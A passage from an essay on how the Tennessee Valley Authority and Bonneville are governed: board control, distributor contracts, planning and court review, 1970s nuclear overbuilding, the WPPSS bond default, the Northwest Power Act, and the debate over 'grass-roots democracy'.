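Presidents have found it hard to steer the TVA through appointments. Jimmy Carter chose David Freeman as chairman, and Freeman tried to make the agency a national "energy laboratory" for efficiency, solar power and electric vehicles. Local distributors attacked his conservation programmes as an expensive distraction from rising rates, although the TVA's nuclear reactors were the main cause of the increases. The plan faded under Ronald Reagan. Joe Biden wanted carbon-free electricity nationwide by 2035, but his nominees waited a long time for Senate confirmation, and the TVA later planned one of the country's largest expansions of gas-fired generation.

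Presidents can act faster by dismissing directors. Franklin Roosevelt removed the first chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938, and a federal appeals court upheld his power to do so. In August 2020 Donald Trump removed two directors, including a chairman he had appointed, over a plan to outsource 120 information technology jobs. The TVA cancelled the plan within days. But Trump had also demanded that the board replace the chief executive, who earned more than $8 million a year, with someone paid $500,000. The board kept the chief executive, whose pay reached $10.5 million by 2023.

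The dismissals of 2025 went further and left the board without the five directors it needed for a quorum. In March, Blackburn and Tennessee's other senator, Bill Hagerty, published an article urging Trump to reshape the TVA so that it would lead the country in building new reactors. About a week later Trump dismissed a director. On 1 April he dismissed the chairman, Joe Ritch, a day after the TVA had announced Don Moul as its next chief executive. Both directors were Biden nominees, and Trump gave no reasons for dismissing them. Four directors remained, and Trump dismissed another in June.

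Without a quorum, the TVA can continue routine operations and programmes the board has already approved, but the board cannot start new initiatives, change the agency's strategic direction or make major policy decisions. So for about nine months the dismissals mostly strengthened the chief executive, because no working board could give him new instructions. The Senate confirmed new directors in December 2025. One of them, Randy Jones of Alabama, took his seat in January, according to *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA* (Everett, 2026).

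In February 2026 the new board voted unanimously to keep two large coal plants open, reversing earlier decisions to retire them, according to *Years in the making, TVA’s long-term energy plan misses the mark* (Barnes, 2026). In April it chose Mike Skaggs to replace the retiring Moul. Skaggs earned $317,000 in the rest of that financial year, compared with $9.5 million for Moul, according to *Retired TVA CEO Don Moul made $9.5M last year* (Dassow, 2026).

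Welton and colleagues, writing before these events, judged presidential control to be weak. The 2026 decisions suggest it can be fairly strong when a president replaces much of the board and the region's senators share his aims. Biden never had those senators' support.

The board may soon lose its quorum again. The terms of two of its six directors, Arthur Graham and Bobby Klein, ended in May 2026, and the law lets them stay only until 3 January 2027. Trump nominated Graham for another term and Lee Beaman for Klein's seat. As of early November, the responsible Senate committee had scheduled no hearings for either nominee, according to WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026). On 3 December Trump nominated four more people, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026). A single confirmation should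 be enough to preserve the quorum. If the Senate confirms nobody, the board will be unable to make major decisions at its next scheduled meeting, in February.

### The board and its chief executive

A board with a quorum can hire and fire the chief executive, set rates and approve large projects. But its members work part-time and get nearly all their information from staff who work for the chief executive. Welton and colleagues cite a book by the journalist Russell Gold, *Superpower*, which describes how one chief executive failed to bring the board an offer of cheap wind power from outside the region.

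The board has also delegated some of its largest decisions to the chief executive. It let him choose what would replace retiring coal plants, and in several cases he chose gas over renewable energy with storage. The board can influence such choices through his pay, but until recently the bonus formula rewarded the performance of coal, nuclear and gas plants, which gave him little reason to build solar farms or batteries.

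In November 2026 the board split the top job in two. The chief executive now advises on strategy and major investments, while a president runs daily operations and reports to both the chief executive and the board. The directors therefore have a second senior executive to question, but they still have no staff of their own.

### What it costs a town to leave

Customers can usually put pressure on a supplier by threatening to leave. One local power company, the municipal utility in Bristol, Virginia, did leave the TVA. While Congress was drafting the 1992 law, the utility persuaded its congressman to add an exception to the TVA's exemption, so that outside suppliers could reach the town. It then signed a contract with a private utility that would save it about $70 million over seven years.

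The TVA fought back by threatening to sue for stranded costs, meaning the cost of plants it had built partly to serve Bristol. It also tried to win over the town's large industrial customers and warned of blackouts. Bristol stayed out for about a decade, and competition saved the town money for several years. It returned to the TVA in 2008, when rising wholesale power prices made the TVA's price attractive.

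Few other towns could try the same thing, because they lacked Bristol's exception. In 2019 the TVA offered its local power companies a new contract that made leaving even harder. It runs for twenty years and renews every year, so a company that gives notice at the end of 2026 remains bound until the end of 2046. In return, the company gets a 3.1 percent discount on wholesale power and may obtain up to 5 percent of its electricity from other sources.

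The TVA argues that the contracts give local companies certainty about rates. The contracts probably also make it cheaper to finance power stations that take decades to pay off. Several local companies believed they could buy cleaner and cheaper power elsewhere, and some said the TVA had pressured them into signing. A group of them asked FERC to open the TVA's lines to other suppliers, but FERC declined in 2021. By September 2023, 147 of the 153 companies had signed.

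Memphis is the best-known exception. Its utility rejected the contract in 2022, which it could do because the city is at the edge of the TVA's territory, close to another regional electricity market. Companies that can choose where to locate also have leverage. For example, the TVA has arranged solar power for Google's data centres but has done much less to add solar power for ordinary customers.

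### How the public can take part in planning

The integrated resource plan is the main public document on what the TVA will build. Since 1992 the law has required the TVA to plan for the lowest cost and to let the public comment before it adds a major new energy source. The TVA combines this planning with the environmental review that federal agencies must carry out for large projects.

The TVA began work on a plan in 2023 with a working group of 24 people, whom it invited and bound to confidentiality. Staff modelled six possible futures and five strategies, and published a draft in 2024. The public had six weeks to comment in writing, and could also submit written questions to staff at open houses and webinars. Environmental review does not cover reliability or affordability, so comments about bills, which matter most to many customers, had little formal weight. The draft also committed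 the TVA to little, since it allowed for 4 to 19 gigawatts of new gas plants by 2035, and 3 to 20 gigawatts of solar. The board approved a revised plan in August 2026 after a short comment period in July.

A private utility usually has to defend its plan before a state commission. The table, based on Welton and colleagues' account, compares the two procedures.

| | TVA | Typical state commission |
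| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The TVA's own board | An outside regulator with its own staff |
| Getting documents | Freedom-of-information requests | Formal demands for the utility's data, called discovery |
| Outside experts | Written comments, with no right to testify | Testimony at a hearing where opponents can challenge it |
| Who takes part in detail | An invited working group | Groups that apply to join the case, called intervenors |

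Campaign groups in the Valley tried to get the same treatment by sending the TVA a "motion to intervene", as if it were a regulator. The TVA declined to hold a hearing with expert testimony, so the groups held their own in January 2024, where state and federal lawmakers joined residents in criticising the planned gas plants. Tennessee members of Congress Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Tim Burchett, a Republican, later introduced a bill to require discovery and evidentiary hearings. In September 2026, Appalachian Voices' *Keep TVA affordable and accountable to the people* listed three bills before Congress to make the agency more open and accountable.

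It is less clear that state-style hearings would lead to better decisions. In 2023 the TVA got 53 percent of its electricity from carbon-free sources, while six large private utilities in the Southeast got between 20 and 39 percent. The TVA owes most of that lead to reactors and dams it built long ago, so the lead isn't evidence that it plans well now.

The TVA's record on energy efficiency is much worse. A 2023 analysis found that its programmes saved electricity equal to 0.01 percent of its annual sales, compared with 0.19 percent for southeastern utilities and 0.68 percent nationally. Welton and colleagues attribute much of the national gap to state laws that require savings, which suggests that a binding target may matter more than a hearing. The TVA has since promised to spend $1.5 billion on improving efficiency and managing demand by 2027.

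### What the courts will review

In 2010 the TVA changed its rates to reflect what it said it cost to serve each group of customers. This moved costs from industry to households, although the TVA Act gives homes and farms priority. A residential customer named Holbrook sued, claiming that the change had shifted nearly half a billion dollars onto households in its first several years.

In *Holbrook v. TVA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that it could not review the rates, because the Act contained no "clear guidance or instruction" for judges to apply. The court therefore did not decide whether the TVA had treated households fairly. The Act still contains a preference for small customers, but they have no way to enforce it. A measurable rule, such as a limit on how fast household rates can rise relative to industrial ones, would have given the court a standard to apply.

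Courts have been more willing to act when a law is specific. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the TVA's Tellico Dam because it threatened an endangered fish, though Congress later authorised the dam. Appalachian Voices is now suing over the Kingston and Cumberland plants under environmental law. Challenges to the TVA's planning process have been less successful. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the process against a suit by the Kentucky coal industry.

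### Two kinds of accountability, both incomplete

Welton and colleagues argue that these problems all arise because Congress gave the TVA parts of two systems of accountability, and each part weakens the other.

A private utility answers to its shareholders, who lose money if managers invest badly and can respond by selling their shares, voting against directors or suing a board that neglects its duties to them. The TVA copied the chief executive, part-time board and bonuses of a private company, but it has no shareholders. Its ratepayers bear the cost of bad investments but cannot respond in any of these ways. Although bondholders could in theory apply some pressure, so far they have not pushed the TVA to change its approach to energy.

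A public agency answers to voters through the officials who fund and direct it. Congress and the president originally oversaw the TVA in this way, and local power companies had some choice about whether to buy its electricity. The laws of 1959, 1998 and 2005 weakened congressional and presidential oversight, and the long contracts left the local companies almost no choice. Ratepayers therefore lack much of the influence that voters have over a public agency, and they don't have the protections of investors either.

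This account of who has power is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the TVA performs badly as a utility. In 2019 its household rates were lower than those of more than half of American utilities, and its industrial rates were lower than those of three-quarters of comparable ones. By 2022 its debt was at its lowest level in thirty years. Welton and colleagues accept most of this record. They object that Congress created the TVA to do more than a private utility would, and its present structure gives nobody enough power to make it do so.

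There is also a good case for keeping politicians at a distance. Power stations take years to build and run for decades, much longer than a president's term. In the 1950s private competitors used Congress to block the TVA's growth, and in 2025 a few dismissals stopped its board from working. But Welton and colleagues note that many people blame an inattentive Congress for letting the TVA build too many reactors. The current structure protects the TVA's budget from annual politics but leaves its directors easy to dismiss.

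### More competition, or stronger public control?

Some politicians have wanted to end public ownership. The Obama administration's 2014 budget proposed a strategic review of the TVA, on the grounds that the agency had met its original goals. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a private owner might put profit ahead of flood control when managing the dams, and that most people with a stake in the TVA wanted it to remain federal. The proposal did not lead to a sale. Some observers expected Trump to revive the idea in 2025, but the TVA is still a federal corporation.

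Welton and colleagues set out two less drastic options. One would expose the TVA to competition. Congress would remove the fence, release local companies from their twenty-year contracts and subject the TVA to FERC regulation and antitrust law. Towns could then leave, as Bristol did, and the TVA would have to listen to them to keep their business. However, each departure would leave fewer customers to pay for flood control and the TVA's other public work. Price competition would also put pressure on its labour standards. Unions represent 60 percent of the TVA's employees and contractors, although they are weak in the region.

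The other option, which they prefer, would strengthen public control. Directors would work full time, serve longer terms and have their own analysts. Planning would include evidence and hearings like those held by state commissions, and local power companies might get seats on the board. The TVA could make some of these changes without Congress, such as opening up its planning and giving directors more support. Giving local power companies seats is risky, because they were among those who fought Freeman's conservation programmes in the 1970s while the reactors were driving up their costs.

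Welton and colleagues also think that if the country wants the TVA to test expensive new technology, federal taxpayers should help pay for it. Otherwise, Valley ratepayers would bear the losses from an experiment meant to benefit everyone. Regular appropriations would bring back the yearly vote that the TVA's directors worked to escape in 1959. Welton and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because Congress would pay attention to the TVA again. They also suggest that the federal government guarantee to cover a share of cost overruns. If Congress committed to that before construction began, it would protect ratepayers without giving the TVA's competitors a yearly chance to block its budget.

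## What happened when the authorities built for demand that never came?

Valley ratepayers have good reason to worry about paying for unproven technology, because they have done it before. In the 1960s and 1970s the TVA ordered far more nuclear reactors than its customers turned out to need. In the same years, with Bonneville's encouragement, public utilities in the Pacific Northwest made a similar mistake, which led to what was then the largest municipal bond default in US history.

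### Seventeen reactors

The TVA decided in 1965 to build its first three reactors because it expected nuclear power to cost less than coal. By the mid-1970s it had committed to 17 reactors at seven sites, with a combined capacity of more than 21 gigawatts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TVA Prepares to Write Final Nuclear Chapters*. No other utility in the world had planned so many. In 1976 the TVA said reactors would make up 45 percent of its capacity by 1985.

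The TVA was building many nuclear reactors with almost no experience of running them. Bradford (2016), a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that when work began on the Bellefonte plant in Alabama in 1974, the TVA had 16 reactors under construction and one that had operated for a few months. Each was at least four times as large as any American plant with a long operating record.

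The TVA's managers had reasons to expect growth. Between 1970 and 1973 the Valley's economy grew by 7.1 percent a year, compared with 4.7 percent for the country, according to testimony to senators from Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (Peach, 1980, *Statement of J. Dexter Peach*). The managers also remembered that the dams' cheap electricity had attracted customers to use it. But after inflation, household electricity prices in the Valley, which had fallen by 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, rose by 4.5 percent a year in the 1970s.

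People use less electricity when it costs more. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in consumption for each one percent change in price. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 10 percent price rise cuts consumption by 5 percent. A utility that raises its prices to pay for new power stations therefore reduces the demand the stations were meant to serve. By 1980, the TVA's forecasters suspected they had underestimated this effect.

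Until 1978 the TVA relied on a single forecast, which mostly extended past trends. After the auditors criticised this, it surveyed thousands of households about their appliances and produced a range of forecasts. Each new set was generally lower than the last. In April 1980 the middle forecast was for demand to grow by 3.3 percent a year over the decade, and by August it was about 2.5 percent. The TVA postponed four reactors in May 1979 and again in May 1980, which moved the completion date of the last one from 1986 to 1996.

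Congress raised the TVA's debt limit to $30 billion on 31 October 1979, five months after the first postponement. Welton and colleagues attribute the increase to broad support for nuclear power in Congress and the region. Under the 1959 law, the TVA could borrow up to the limit without asking Congress to approve each plant, so the vote removed outsiders' last chance to stop the programme early.

By late 1980 the TVA's low forecast implied a surplus equal to about six reactors by the early to mid-1990s. Stopping was expensive too. The TVA estimated that by 1987 it would need an extra $586 million a year from customers if it kept four reactors on hold, or $287 million if it cancelled those four at once and postponed two others. In both cases it expected to raise its rates by about 24 percent in 1981 and nearly double them by 1985, before adjusting for inflation, because it would still have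 to borrow heavily to finish its other reactors.

Peach advised the TVA to postpone four to six reactors, spend as little as possible on them and wait for better information. This was sensible given how uncertain demand was. In hindsight, cancelling them immediately would probably have been cheaper, since the TVA later abandoned all six.

### Why customers blamed conservation

The rate rises came while David Freeman was chairman and was promoting insulation, solar water heating and other ways to save energy. Most of the decisions to build reactors predated him. Local distributors blamed his conservation programmes rather than the reactors because nuclear power was popular in the Valley.

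Their complaint had some basis. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 and spends 50 cents on fuel for each unit of electricity. If it sells 100 units, it must charge $1.50 for each. If customers save 10 units, the utility spends less on fuel but has to spread the same fixed costs over 90 units, so the price rises to $1.61. Households that insulated their homes still pay less overall, but their neighbours pay more. When a utility is short of capacity, savings have the opposite effect, because each unit saved helps it avoid building an expensive new plant.

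The TVA's surplus had therefore weakened the case for conservation. Peach told the senators that the programmes might not lower costs for ratepayers as a whole until about 1993 on the TVA's middle forecast, or about 2002 on the low one. Welton and colleagues suggest that a vigorous conservation programme might have held rates down. Both could be right, because the value of savings depends on whether the reactors are already built. Savings do little good once a reactor is finished, but in 1980 many of the TVA's reactors were far from complete, and lower demand would have let it cancel more of them sooner. But in April 1980 a TVA spokesman said that all its conservation efforts would not remove the need for a single planned reactor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *TVA pushes ahead with giant nuclear power complex*.

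The TVA cancelled eight unfinished reactors between 1982 and 1984. It stopped work on the two at Bellefonte in 1988, when they were 90 percent and 58 percent complete. In 2011 the board approved spending $4.9 billion to finish one of them, because its long-term plan showed a need for the capacity by 2020. In its 2015 plan, the TVA expected demand to grow by only 1 percent a year and left the reactor out, and it then moved to sell the site, according to ENR's *TVA Entertains Options to Reuse Alabama Mothballed Nuke Site*. The TVA finished seven of the original 17 reactors, the last in 2016.

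Bradford estimates that the cancellations involved $10 billion or more. The TVA recovered the cost from ratepayers over several decades. Lenders had little reason to object. Many investors assume that the federal government would stand behind the TVA's bonds, although it does not formally guarantee them.

### How the Washington plants were financed

The Washington Public Power Supply System was a joint agency of public utilities in Washington State, founded in 1957 to build power stations for them. It had no retail customers. Before the 1970s it had built only a small hydroelectric plant and a generating station that used steam from a government reactor. It then set out to build five large nuclear plants at once.

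The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later investigated the project, and much of the detailed record comes from the SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988). The report traces the demand forecasts to an industry committee that added up individual utilities' figures and checked only the arithmetic. Bonneville prepared the figures for many of the smaller utilities. Some utilities ignored the effect of price on demand. When a company was considering several sites for one factory, each local utility could include that factory in its own forecast.

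The table compares the region's forecasts with actual use, in average megawatts. One average megawatt is a megawatt supplied continuously for a year.

| Year | Forecast made in 1974 | Latest forecast | Actual use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–80 | 17,339 | 15,687 | 14,866 |
| 1980–81 | 18,257 | 16,293 | 14,830 |
| 1981–82 | 19,199 | 16,105 | 15,105 |

The 1974 forecast of electricity demand for 1981–82 was 27 percent too high, and even the 1981 forecast was 7 percent too high. The planners also assumed the dams would produce only as much as in the worst drought on record. In an average year the dams produced 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts more, roughly the output of two of the planned reactors. Planning for drought is prudent, but the Supply System did not tell investors how large this margin was.

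For plants 1, 2 and 3, Bonneville took on the risk through net billing, an arrangement Congress authorised in 1970. More than 100 utilities bought shares in the plants' output and passed them on to Bonneville. Each utility paid the Supply System for its share of the costs, and Bonneville subtracted the same amount from the utility's power bill. For example, a town might owe Bonneville $10 million a year and have a $3 million share of a plant's costs. It would pay $3 million to the Supply System and $7 million to Bonneville, so its total spending would not change at first. Bonneville would recover the missing $3 million by raising its rates for all its customers.

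Net billing made an expensive plant look cheap, because Bonneville combined its cost with the very low cost of power from the dams. It also made the bonds safe for investors, because the utilities had to pay, and Bonneville had to credit them, even if a plant never produced any electricity.

### Plants 4 and 5

Bonneville could not sign further net-billing agreements for plants 4 and 5, so the Supply System asked utilities to back them directly. Eighty-eight utilities in seven states signed take-or-pay contracts, which required them to pay the costs even if the plants were never finished. Only 19 were members of the Supply System, and the rest promised to pay for plants they would not own and had little power to control.

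Bonneville gave the utilities a strong reason to sign. In June 1976 it formally notified its preference customers that it could not guarantee to meet their needs after July 1983. The contracts for plants 4 and 5 took effect three weeks later. Bonneville's notice followed from the forecasts, so an error in the forecasts led it to warn of a shortage, and small utilities could not easily ignore that warning.

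The Supply System originally estimated that plants 4 and 5 would cost $2.25 billion together. By May 1981 the estimate was almost $12 billion. The Supply System had already sold $2.25 billion of bonds, as much as the original estimate, but plant 4 was only 16 percent complete and plant 5 was 11 percent complete.

Its managers had kept the official budgets low, a policy they called "tight but attainable", because they thought a generous budget would encourage overspending. In 1980 the agency itself calculated that the new budgets had only a 20 percent chance of being enough. That November its staff estimated that all five plants would cost $4.4 billion more than planned. The managing director rejected the estimate, and investors never heard about it.

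Investors kept lending for four years. The two main rating agencies did not lower their ratings in that time, largely because they relied on the 88 utilities' promise to pay. The utilities owed nothing until the plants were finished or until 1988, so the Supply System sold new bonds to pay the interest on the old ones. Investors did show some doubt. In February 1977 the Supply System borrowed at about the average rate for municipal bonds, but by December 1980 it was paying two percentage points more. Insurance companies bought fewer of the bonds. Investment trusts, which sold units mainly to individuals, bought more because of the high interest and eventually held about a quarter of them.

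Financing collapsed when the utilities were asked to start paying interest. In May 1981 the Supply System announced that its five plants would cost $23.9 billion, up from $15.9 billion a year earlier, and its managing director recommended halting work on plants 4 and 5. The bond underwriters said they could sell more bonds only if the 88 utilities began paying half the interest. Utilities with large shares refused unless the whole region helped to pay. The Supply System cancelled both plants in January 1982.

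### The default, and who paid

The utilities still owed the money for the cancelled plants. OPALCO, a cooperative in Washington's San Juan Islands, faced a $45 million share over thirty years and would have had to raise its members' rates by 60 percent to pay it. The cooperative filed for bankruptcy protection at the end of 1982.

On 15 June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court released the state's municipal utilities from their contracts, which covered 68 percent of the Supply System's share of the costs. State law allowed these utilities to buy electricity and to build and own power stations, but the court held that they had no authority to guarantee somebody else's power station in exchange for a possible share of its output. A dissenting opinion treated the contracts as ordinary purchases of power. The Supply System's lawyers had settled similar doubts about earlier projects by bringing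 test cases or asking legislators to change the law, but had done neither this time.

Later rulings released the remaining utilities, and the Supply System defaulted on all $2.25 billion. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

Ratepayers bore the cost of the other failed plants. The Supply System had sold about $6.2 billion of bonds for plants 1, 2 and 3, but it finished only plant 2, which began operating in 1984. Some customers challenged the net-billing contracts and lost, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1986, according to an update in the Washington Public Power Supply System's *1985 Annual Report* (1985). Bonneville therefore kept paying for all three plants and charging its customers for them.

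The default did not shut the Supply System out of the bond market for long. In 1989 investors rushed to buy about $740 million of new bonds that refinanced the debt on plants 1 and 3, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investors Warm to WPPSS Bonds* (1989). Neither plant had produced electricity, but the investors' confidence was reasonable because Bonneville's customers backed the bonds. The agency, now called Energy Northwest, supplies power to more than 1.5 million customers, according to Martorelli (2022).

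### The Northwest Power Act of 1980

Congress passed the Northwest Power Act in December 1980, after the cost overruns had become obvious but before the default. The Act gave Bonneville new authority to buy the output of other organisations' plants on long contracts and spread the cost across its customers. The utilities behind plants 4 and 5 had hoped that such a law would let Bonneville relieve them of the plants.

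That power alone could have led to more projects like the first three plants, so Congress added several controls. It created a planning council, now called the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. The governors of Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington each appoint two members. The council writes a twenty-year power plan, including its own forecast of demand, and reviews it at least every five years. This gave the region a public forecast from a body that does not build power plants or sell electricity.

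The Act also ranks the ways of meeting demand. Conservation comes first, followed by renewable energy, then plants that use waste heat or burn fuel very efficiently, and finally everything else. All of them must be cost-effective, but conservation qualifies even if it costs up to 10 percent more than the alternative.

The dams badly damaged the Columbia's salmon runs, so the council must also write a fish and wildlife programme, based mainly on recommendations from tribes and state and federal wildlife agencies. Bonneville pays for much of it from its rates.

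Finally, Bonneville must hold formal hearings before it changes its rates. Customers and other interested groups can submit evidence and cross-examine Bonneville's witnesses. The administrator bases the decision on that record, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviews the decision, and a federal appeals court can hear challenges. The TVA's customers have no comparable procedure.

### What the council can make Bonneville do

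The council's power is greatest over large, long-term purchases of electricity. Before Bonneville contracts for more than 50 average megawatts for over five years, it must hold a public hearing and determine whether the purchase is consistent with the council's plan. If it is not, Bonneville needs an Act of Congress to go ahead. A rule like this would have forced a public test of the forecasts behind the five reactors before anyone signed the contracts.

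The rule has rarely been needed to block a large plant, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time it took effect. Conservation offers more evidence that the Act made a difference. By the council's count, the Northwest has saved more than 7,000 average megawatts since the late 1970s, although this includes savings from building codes and appliance standards that might have come without the Act.

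The council has much less control over how Bonneville runs its business. It cannot set rates, choose or dismiss the administrator, or block a decision simply because it disagrees. It also cannot make local utilities follow its plan when they build their own power stations.

Its power over the treatment of fish is also limited. Bonneville must use its funds consistently with the fish and wildlife programme, but the agencies that run the dams need only take the programme into account as far as practicable. Courts have tended to let Bonneville decide how to balance fish against its other duties. A federal appeals court ruled that Bonneville had not broken its duty to treat fish equitably when it declared an emergency during the 2001 drought, according to the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Appeals Court Rules in BPA’s Favor on 2001 Power Emergency*. The same court later rejected a claim that Bonneville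 should have spent more on fish and wildlife instead of lowering its rates, as RTO Insider's *Idaho Conservation League* reports.

### Who governs Bonneville now

The Secretary of Energy now appoints Bonneville's administrator. Like the TVA, Bonneville covers its costs from sales, so Congress does not vote on its operating budget each year. Bonneville is seeking a 6.3 percent rate increase, according to OPB's *Bonneville Power Administration asks to hike its electricity rates by 6.3%* (2026).

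Bonneville lost several hundred of its roughly 3,000 staff when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in early 2025, although it soon got permission to bring some of them back. The Energy Department dismissed many employees who were still on probation, and others accepted the government's offer to leave. The cuts saved taxpayers almost nothing, because ratepayers pay the salaries. Self-financing had freed Bonneville from annual appropriations, but as part of the Energy Department it still had to follow the administration's orders on staffing.

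Bonneville has had more freedom to choose a regional power market. In a day-ahead market, the operator collects offers to supply electricity for each hour of the next day and picks the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. Bonneville could join a market run by California's grid operator or a smaller one, Markets+, run by the Southwest Power Pool in Arkansas.

The Bonneville Power Administration chose Markets+ in May 2025, after a public process of several years. Its *BPA issues day-ahead market policy to pursue participation in SPP market* (2025) gives the main reasons as value to customers and a governance structure that would preserve the benefits of the federal dams. California's governor appoints the board of the state's grid operator, so Bonneville had some reason to fear that the operator would favour Californians.

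The choice was unpopular with many elected officials. *Bonneville Power Administration’s Energy Market Choice Will Cause Widespread Harm*, by the environmental law organisation Earthjustice, accuses Bonneville of ignoring the region's US senators, the governors of Oregon and Washington, and state utility commissions. Earthjustice represents five groups that sued to overturn the decision, and their *Opening Brief* (2025) argues that Bonneville put its worries about governance ahead of substantial savings and failed to follow the council's power plan. Trade associations for utilities and large energy users have asked to join the case on Bonneville's side, according to RTO Insider's *BPA Supported by Trade Orgs in Suit over Day-ahead Market Decision*.

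In 2026 Bonneville confirmed that it would start trading in Markets+ in October 2028, but by September it was considering a switch to the Californian market. Howland (2026) reported in *Bonneville eyes switch to CAISO’s EDAM from Southwest Power Pool’s Markets+* that Travis Kavulla of Bonneville had set out the governance changes it would want before switching. So far, neither the council nor the governors have been able to make this choice for Bonneville. The Act gives the region a strong voice on power plants, but no equivalent rule covers market decisions, which can affect bills just as much.

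### Why these utilities overbuilt

Three conditions made the overbuilding likely. Customers could not switch suppliers, so the utilities could expect to recover the cost of a mistake from them. Lenders knew this and charged low interest without examining the projects closely. The organisations that wanted to build either forecast demand themselves or relied on forecasts from utilities that faced no penalty for guessing too high. These conditions reinforced each other, because high forecasts justified more borrowing and captive customers made the borrowing look safe.

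The overbuilding was partly an honest mistake. Few forecasters anticipated the oil shocks or the slowdown of the 1970s, and a shortage of electricity would also have been costly. But honest forecasts should sometimes be too low, and these were too high year after year. Other groups had less optimistic forecasts for the Northwest at the time.

Private utilities made the same mistake. American utilities of all kinds cancelled about half of the roughly 250 reactors they ordered. The TVA cancelled ten of 17, and the Supply System abandoned four of five. The two public authorities' higher cancellation rates are weak evidence against public ownership, because they placed many of their orders in the early 1970s and reactors ordered late were the most likely to be cancelled.

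Private ownership can also add a reason to overbuild. State regulators usually let a private utility earn a return on the money it invests in equipment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that this encourages utilities to choose expensive construction over cheaper alternatives, as Phenomenal World recounts. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, the private utility Georgia Power charged households for more than a decade before the new reactors produced any electricity. Its shareholders earned more as the cost rose, according to Breakthrough Journal's *The Public Power Anchor, Part II*. The TVA's managers did not stand to profit from higher construction costs.

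Customers of private utilities have one protection that TVA customers lack. State regulators can refuse to let a utility charge customers for a bad investment, which leaves its investors with the loss. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 largely because state law barred it from charging customers for its Seabrook plant before the plant was running. This protection varies by state, and in Georgia it did little for households.

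The Supply System's history suggests that backers check budgets more closely when they expect to pay soon. Bonneville knew it would have to raise its rates to cover plants 1, 2 and 3, so it asked for an analysis of whether their budgets were realistic and used higher estimates in its own planning. In August 1980 it got the Supply System to warn investors in plant 1 that the budget would probably be too low. A month earlier, the Supply System had sold bonds for plants 4 and 5 without that warning. The 88 backers of those two plants did not expect to pay anything for years, and their committee had taken little part in major decisions until the Supply System asked them to accept earlier payments. Public bodies that now plan power stations around forecasts of AI demand could give the expected users a reason to check budgets by making them pay a share from the start.

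## Was the TVA's "grass-roots democracy" real?

The small utilities that backed the last two Washington plants had little say in them. The TVA's leaders claimed to have found a better way to involve local people in a large public project. David Lilienthal, the director who had put electricity first, called it grass-roots democracy and made the phrase famous in his 1944 book, *TVA: Democracy on the March*. The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) argued that the agency had won local support partly by handing its farm programme to the region's established farm interests. Most later writing responds to one of these two books.

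### Lilienthal's case

Lilienthal thought that a river crossing several states needed a single authority with national powers, because no state can control a flood that begins in another. But he also thought that officials in Washington made slow decisions and applied uniform rules to places they had never seen. He proposed separating authority from administration, a distinction he took from the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville. Congress would set the goals and grant the powers. An agency based in the region would make as many decisions as possible there and carry them out through the region's existing institutions.

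Using existing institutions was the most original part of the doctrine. If the TVA had hired its own farm advisers, it would have duplicated the ones each county already had, and the Valley would have lost the new advisers' skills when the programme ended. Paying a state college or a town to do the work would leave that institution stronger. Lilienthal also believed that people learn self-government through practical work. A farmer who tries a new crop and explains the results to his neighbours takes part in public life in a way that an occasional vote does not allow. Experts who live near the people they advise also hear about their own mistakes sooner.

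He offered three main kinds of evidence. The first came from farms. At Muscle Shoals the TVA's chemists had begun making concentrated phosphate fertiliser, and they needed to know how it performed on ordinary land. Farmers in a community met their county's agricultural adviser and chose a neighbour's farm for a trial. The TVA supplied the fertiliser free. In return, the farmer paid the freight, drew up a plan for his whole farm, used the phosphate on grasses and legumes that hold the soil, and kept records for his neighbours to inspect. Thousands of farmers joined voluntarily.

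Lilienthal's evidence of grass-roots democracy in the power programme was the local distributors. Towns voted to buy out private power lines, set up their own electricity boards and signed contracts with the TVA. These contracts fixed the prices a town could charge and limited what it could do with the revenue, so towns had less freedom than his account suggests. Still, running a utility gave many towns experience they had lacked. A favourable review of his book in the Virginia Quarterly Review describes one community where the new power board did so well that residents wanted it to take over the whole local government. The TVA also expected cities to work for the terminals they wanted on the new waterway.

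His evidence on labour was even stronger. The TVA recognised its workers' right to organise in 1935, when few large employers in the South did. In 1940 it signed a general agreement with a council of craft unions, which then negotiated wages with it regularly. The TVA Act required it to pay the wages prevailing in the area, and the Secretary of Labor settled disputes over what those were.

Lilienthal was defending an agency he helped to run, and he chose his examples accordingly. The people in them also had different amounts of power. A union could withhold its agreement and take a wage dispute to someone outside the TVA. A farmer could decline free fertiliser but had no say in what the farm programme was for or who else received the fertiliser. Judging the doctrine in farming requires knowing who ran the local institutions that the TVA worked through.

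### Selznick's study

Selznick was a doctoral student at Columbia University when he spent about a year in the Valley in 1942 and 1943. The TVA let him read its files and interview its staff. He concentrated on the farm programme, where the agency relied most heavily on existing institutions, and compared the official doctrine with how people in the programme made decisions. This approach could uncover arrangements that never appeared in an annual report. It also makes parts of the study hard to check, because some of his evidence came from private conversations.

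Selznick's teacher Robert Merton had encouraged sociologists to look for the effects of an institution that its members neither intend nor acknowledge. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, describes how Selznick applied this idea to large organisations. Every organisation has a formal structure of rules, tasks and delegated powers, but it also develops an informal one as its members deal with lasting problems that the rules do not cover. Leaders in such a system need other people's consent, and they often have to make concessions to get it.

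Selznick called one kind of concession co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". He distinguished two types by what the outsiders receive.

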